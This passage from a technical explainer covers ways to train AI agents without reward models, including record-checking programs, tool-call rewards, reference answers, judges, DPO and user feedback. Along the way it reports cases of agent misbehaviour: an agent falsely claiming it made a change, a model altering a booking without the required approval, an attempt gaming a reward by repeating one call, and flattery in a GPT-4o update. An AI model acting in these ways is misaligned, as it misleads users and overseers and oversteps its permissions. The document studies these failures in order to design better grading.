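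The proposed solutions try to make the judgment easier. Besides the assistants that Leike and colleagues proposed, one option is debate, in which two models argue for different answers and a person decides between them. The hope is that each model will expose the other's errors. For the tax rule, one model might have to quote the law while the other looks for an exception.

Researchers can test this kind of help on work that experts can still check. For example, people without accounting training could judge invoice memos with a model's assistance, and accountants could check their verdicts. If the assisted verdicts were accurate, a developer could use them to update the grader, but she would still have to assume that the method works equally well on memos accountants can't check.

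## When can an agent be trained without a reward model?

Developers have good reason to look for alternatives to reward models, because keeping a reward model accurate takes a steady supply of expert labels, and the agent may still find a way to exploit the model. The argument for reward models rests on four claims: every attempt needs a score, no available program captures the goal, people can't grade enough attempts, and demonstrations leave too much out. Most alternatives depend on one of these claims being false.

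### Checking what the agent changed

Office agents usually work by changing records, which a program can read. Microsoft's *How we built ThinkingBox to measure whether agents finish the job* gives the example of a traveler who asks a support agent for a quiet hotel room. The agent replies that it has added the request, but the booking's field for special requests is still empty. A program that looks up the booking will detect this failure, which a judge that reads only the reply might miss.

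ThinkingBox is a set of simulated workplaces for tasks like this. Every attempt starts from the same fictional records, and a language model plays the user, who gives details such as the booking reference only when the agent asks. Afterwards, a program compares the records with those that a correct attempt would leave. Any route to the right records passes. Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, define the reward as a product:

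reward = c₁ × c₂ × … × cₘ

Each c is 1 if the attempt passes that check and 0 if it fails, so one failure makes the whole reward zero. Under a weighted sum, good work elsewhere could make up for that failure.

The program compares the whole final state, so the developer only has to specify the changes she expects and doesn't have to foresee every unrequested act. The program can reject any other change, including, as *Mining Agent Skills from Production Traces* (2026) points out, the result of a correct action on the wrong record.

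Li, Ko and colleagues used GRPO to train Qwen3.8-27B on this reward. They then tested it 20 times on each of 507 other tasks in retail, travel, car insurance, and IT and staff support. PyTorchKR's *ThinkingBox-Training 공개* (2026), a Korean developer community's account of the experiment, gives the results:

| Measure | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Successful attempts | 51.7% | 60.8% |
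| Tasks solved in all 20 attempts | 38 | 107 |
| Tasks solved at least once | 453 | 446 |

*ThinkingBox* (Kundu and Milletari, 2026) describes a test task in which a traveler wanted to change a $1,450 hotel booking, which required a manager's approval. The untrained model made the change without approval in 15 of 20 attempts. After 50 training steps, it left the booking and payments unchanged in all 20 attempts.

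Training made the agent more consistent but didn't increase the number of tasks it could solve at least once. The choice of training tasks may be part of the reason. GRPO needs mixed results to learn from, so Microsoft's researchers selected 187 tasks that the untrained model sometimes solved and sometimes failed, which left out the tasks it always failed.

It's also unclear how far the improvement extends. Microsoft hasn't published the 187 tasks, and PyTorchKR found that Microsoft describes the test as covering unfamiliar domains in its blog post, but new tasks in the same domains in its code repository. Li, Ko and colleagues also excluded tasks whose outcomes they couldn't verify, so the experiment doesn't show what share of office work a program can grade.

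### Checking the agent's tool calls

A program can also grade the calls an agent makes. Vissa, Mane and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Next-Token Prediction*, built small imitations of Jira and Confluence, Atlassian's software for tracking work and sharing documents. One kind of task required the agent to create a Jira sub-task and a Confluence page. The agent earned 0.10 for each of nine values it got right in its calls. It could earn another 0.45 for finishing both parts and for good habits, such as reading a page before adding to it. The program subtracted points for mistakes such as duplicate pages and limited the final reward to between 0 and 1.

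On four kinds of task, Qwen3.5-4B's average reward started between 0.35 and 0.92 and ended between 0.95 and 1.00. The largest gain was in creating Confluence pages, from 0.35 to 1.00. But Vissa and colleagues used only 6 to 12 prompts for each kind of task and had no separate test set. Their results show that the agent learned to satisfy the checks on familiar requests, but they don't show whether it could handle new ones.

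Exact rewards can have loopholes too. On a fifth kind of task, each tool call earned 0.25 up to a maximum of 1, and one attempt got full marks while making the same call nine times. The combined Jira and Confluence reward has a less obvious weakness. Its positive parts add up to 1.35 before the cap of 1 applies, so an attempt that collects every bonus could get three values wrong and still earn 1.

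Vissa and colleagues tuned each reward by hand through trial runs and acknowledge that this won't scale to Atlassian's hundreds of functions. They suggest generating many of the checks automatically from the software's specifications.

### Training on a checkable substitute

When no program can grade the real job, a developer can train the agent on a related job that a program can grade. For an agent that writes research reports, the usual substitute is search questions with short answers. The argument for reward models assumes that the agent has to train on the job it will eventually do, and this approach challenges that assumption.

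Short-answer questions give an agent practice in searching, following leads and combining facts, but they don't teach it what to include in a report, how to organize the report or when to admit uncertainty. DR Tulu, which was trained on long answers, wrote better reports than agents trained mainly on short ones, although the agents also differed in other ways. In the invoice job, "Which invoice did the supplier bill twice?" would be easy to grade. But an agent trained on such questions could learn to stop searching once it has an answer, while the job requires finding every discrepancy.

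Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Controllable and Verifiable Tool-Use Data Synthesis for Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, provide some evidence on how far tool skills carry over. Their system, COVERT, generates small tool-use tasks with a known correct call. It then makes them harder by adding irrelevant tools, rewording the request or hiding the needed result in a long log. The table shows scores for Qwen2.5-14B on two tool-use benchmarks, BFCL and ACEBench. It includes a version trained to imitate examples from TOUCAN, a large collection of synthetic tool-use records:

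| Training | BFCL, overall | BFCL, multi-turn | ACEBench, overall | ACEBench, agent tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56.5 | 15.6 | 53.0 | 14.0 |
| Imitation (TOUCAN) | 59.5 | 18.3 | 48.8 | 24.0 |
| Reinforcement learning (COVERT) | 59.9 | 14.9 | 59.3 | 13.0 |

COVERT improved both overall scores, but scores for longer interactions fell, and the same happened with a smaller model. The declines are only about one point each and may be due to chance, but there is no sign that practice on small tasks helped with longer ones. Xu and colleagues designed COVERT to make tool calls more robust, not to teach long-range planning.

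### Comparing with a reference answer

If an expert has already answered the question, the grader only needs to check whether the agent's answer matches the expert's. A program can do this when the answer is a number, but usually not when it is a sentence.

Suppose the reference answer for the $300 difference is "the supplier corrected the invoice on 14 March". A simple rule could score an answer by dividing the number of distinct words it shares with the reference by the number of distinct words in the two combined. Under this rule, "An email of 14 March replaced the original figure" scores only 3/13, or 0.23, despite having the same meaning as the reference, while "The supplier never corrected the invoice on 14 March" scores 7/8, or 0.88, despite having the opposite meaning.

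In *Expanding RL with Verifiable Rewards Across Diverse Domains*, Su, Yu and colleagues (2025) measured how common this problem is in exam questions. Only 60.3% of the reference answers in mathematics were single numbers or expressions that a rule could check fairly easily. Across a wider range of subjects, including law, medicine and economics, the share was 45.4%.

Su and colleagues then trained Qwen2.5-7B on such questions with different graders. The model gave single written answers, without tools. Before this training, it scored 43.4% in mathematics. Training with the word-overlap rule lowered the score to 41.7%. A rule that checked whether the answer contained the reference raised it to 57.2%, and a language-model judge with 72 billion parameters raised it to 62.7%. The large judge takes a lot of compute to run, so they used 160,000 of its verdicts to train a judge with 7 billion parameters,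 and they report that it worked about as well.

The grader is therefore a learned model again, but its task is easier. It only has to check whether two explanations agree, not work out why the supplier changed the figure. Different judges mostly gave the same verdicts when they had a reference. The 62.7% may still be somewhat too high, because the 72-billion-parameter judge also graded the final test.

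References can be wrong or incomplete. The AI company Thinking Machines, in *Putting Task Expertise into RL Achieves State-of-the-Art Performance on Text-to-SQL*, names an expert-verified training set as one of two crucial improvements in teaching a model to write database queries. That fits Zhu and Kang's finding that errors in similar data made models less accurate. Incomplete references are a greater risk in the invoice job. If the agent finds a real discrepancy that the accountant missed, a comparison with her memo may count it as a mistake.

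### Leaving only the remainder to a judge

A developer can use programs to grade what they can check and a judge to grade the rest. In the quiet-room task, the agent must also tell the traveler that the room is subject to availability. It can phrase this in many ways, so a judge answers one yes-or-no question about the reply, while a program checks the booking and the support ticket. Only 30 of ThinkingBox's 507 tasks need a judge.

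COVERT chooses a grading method by type of task. When the correct call and answer are still valid, a program compares them with the agent's. When a tool returns an error, the agent should report the failure instead of inventing a result, so a judge grades the response. The judge is given the kind of behavior the task tests, which narrows what it has to assess.

Programs can also gather evidence for a judge. In a training recipe from Thinking Machines, a program compares the agent's files before and after the attempt and lists every change. A judge then marks each rubric criterion using this list and the agent's final answer. In the invoice job, an overwritten figure would appear in the list even if the memo didn't mention it. Dumitru and colleagues instead gave their judge the tool calls and outputs, where an unwanted change may be harder to spot.

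When an attempt must pass both the programs and the judge, the programs can make up for a lenient judge. Suppose the programs reject 80% of bad attempts at the invoice job and the judge accepts 30% of the rest. Only 6% of bad attempts then earn a reward. But this protection weakens during training, because the agent learns to avoid the mistakes that the programs catch, and a larger share of its failures are ones that only the judge could detect. If the programs no longer catch any of them, the share of bad attempts that earn a reward rises to 30%.

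### Imitation, distillation and preference pairs

A developer can train an agent to imitate examples without scoring its attempts. This works if the examples cover enough of the situations the agent will face. In the table above, imitation raised the score on ACEBench's agent tasks from 14.0 to 24.0, while reinforcement learning did not improve it. However, on ACEBench's special cases, such as requests that leave out necessary details, the score fell from 68.6 to 27.3 with imitation and rose to 70.4 with reinforcement learning. The examples may have included too few cases where the agent should ask a question or decline. Imitation followed by reinforcement learning had the best overall scores, 62.1 on BFCL and 61.8 on ACEBench.

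Even without a reward model, a grader often selects the training examples. In COVERT, programs check the format and arguments of each generated example, and a language model then reads the whole example and accepts or rejects it. NVIDIA similarly used a judge to filter customer-service conversations. A filter's mistakes do less damage than a reward model's because the agent isn't repeatedly trained against it. That advantage disappears if the developer keeps filtering the agent's own attempts and retraining it on the ones that pass, which is in effect reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 or 0.

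Distillation trains the agent to reproduce the behavior of a stronger model. In one form, the agent makes its own attempts and the stronger model supplies a probability for each possible next word. The agent therefore gets guidance even after a mistake such as opening the wrong email, which recordings of accountants rarely cover. But the developer needs a model that already does the job well, and the agent can learn that model's faults.

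Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, learns from pairs of attempts without a separate reward model. For each pair, the loss is

loss = −log σ(β × (change for chosen − change for rejected))

Each change is the increase in the attempt's log probability since training began, and β is a constant. If β is 0.1 and the log probability has risen by 3 for the chosen memo and fallen by 5 for the rejected one, the term in brackets is 0.1 × (3 + 5) = 0.8. The loss is then 0.37, as in the earlier Bradley–Terry example. Rafailov and colleagues derived DPO from the Bradley–Terry model, and the policy in effect serves as its own reward model.

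DPO does not require running a reward model, but someone still has to pick the better attempt in each pair. A fixed set of pairs also becomes outdated as the agent changes, and people have to grade the new pairs unless a judge or an exact check can do it.

### Signals from real use

Users may grade an agent's work by using it. If a finance lead forwards the agent's memo without editing it, the developer gets a signal about the memo's quality without taking any extra time from the user. This challenges the claim that people can't grade enough attempts to train an agent without a reward model.

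Cursor, which makes programming software, described this kind of training in September 2025. Its Tab model suggests edits that a programmer can accept or ignore. In Cursor's example, the reward is 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one, and 0 for no suggestion. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for a suggestion is 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25, so the model should suggest an edit only when p is above 25%. Cursor reported that the new model made 21% fewer suggestions and had a 28% higher acceptance rate.

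Code suggestions are unusually well suited to training directly on user responses, because a large number of programmers respond within seconds. If 200 finance leads each used the invoice agent once a week, it would take almost ten years to collect 100,000 responses. GRPO also needs several attempts at the same task, but a finance lead wouldn't want four memos about the same invoices, so the developer would need a different baseline. Some results also arrive late. An auditor might find the missing credit note months after the agent sent the memo, when the agent's policy has changed.

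The data is also biased, because users choose which jobs to give the agent and may avoid those it does badly. Xu and colleagues describe real tool-use logs as sparse, private and biased toward successes.

A more serious problem is that users can respond only to what they notice. The finance lead may forward a memo because it looks right, even though its early-payment discount is invented. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, because it had made the model too flattering. OpenAI later said the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which may have weakened the reward that had limited flattery.

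Outcomes outside the conversation are harder to influence with a pleasing answer, but an agent can still learn to bring them about in unwanted ways. A shopping agent rewarded for each completed purchase may learn to pressure people into buying. For the invoice job, a supplier's later confirmation that it billed twice would be a much better signal than the finance lead's approval, although it would cover only the discrepancies the agent reported.

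### What remains for a judge in the invoice job

Suppose the developer creates practice inboxes and plants every discrepancy in them, so she knows the amounts and causes. She also has the agent attach a table to its memo that lists the invoice number, amount and cause of each discrepancy. The agent must choose the cause from a fixed list that includes "cannot be determined".

A program can now check much more than it could with the memo alone. It can find a missing credit note, an invented discount or a table that doesn't begin with the largest discrepancy. It can also compare the spreadsheet and sent mail with a reference, allowing for one new message to the finance lead, to catch an overwritten figure or a refund demand that nobody asked the agent to send.

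The judge still has to check that the memo's text agrees with the table, which is a fairly narrow task. It also has to assess whether the finance lead would find the memo clear and useful, and for that the developer needs her preferences, either in a rubric or as labels for a reward model.

This design works only if the practice inboxes resemble real ones. The agent may learn to find the kinds of error that developers plant but still miss others. With real invoices, an accountant would first have to work out what caused the errors.

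| Feature of the task | Training signal it allows | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| One correct final state | A program that compares records | Unclear wording, lucky guesses |
| Clear rules, but many acceptable results | A program that checks each rule | Anything the rules omit |
| A related task with short answers | An exact check on the substitute | Skills that the substitute doesn't use |
| A known answer with many wordings | A judge with a reference | Good points missing from the reference |
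| Some requirements about records, others about meaning | Exact checks and narrow questions for a judge | Mistakes that only the judge could catch |
| Good examples or a stronger model | Imitation or distillation | Situations or skills that the source lacks |
| Reliable comparisons between attempts | Direct preference training | New mistakes that the pairs don't cover |
| Frequent use with quick, observable results | User behavior | Faults that users don't notice |
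| Quality that depends on a person's judgment | A rubric with a judge, or a reward model trained on that person's labels | Preferences that the rubric or labels don't capture |
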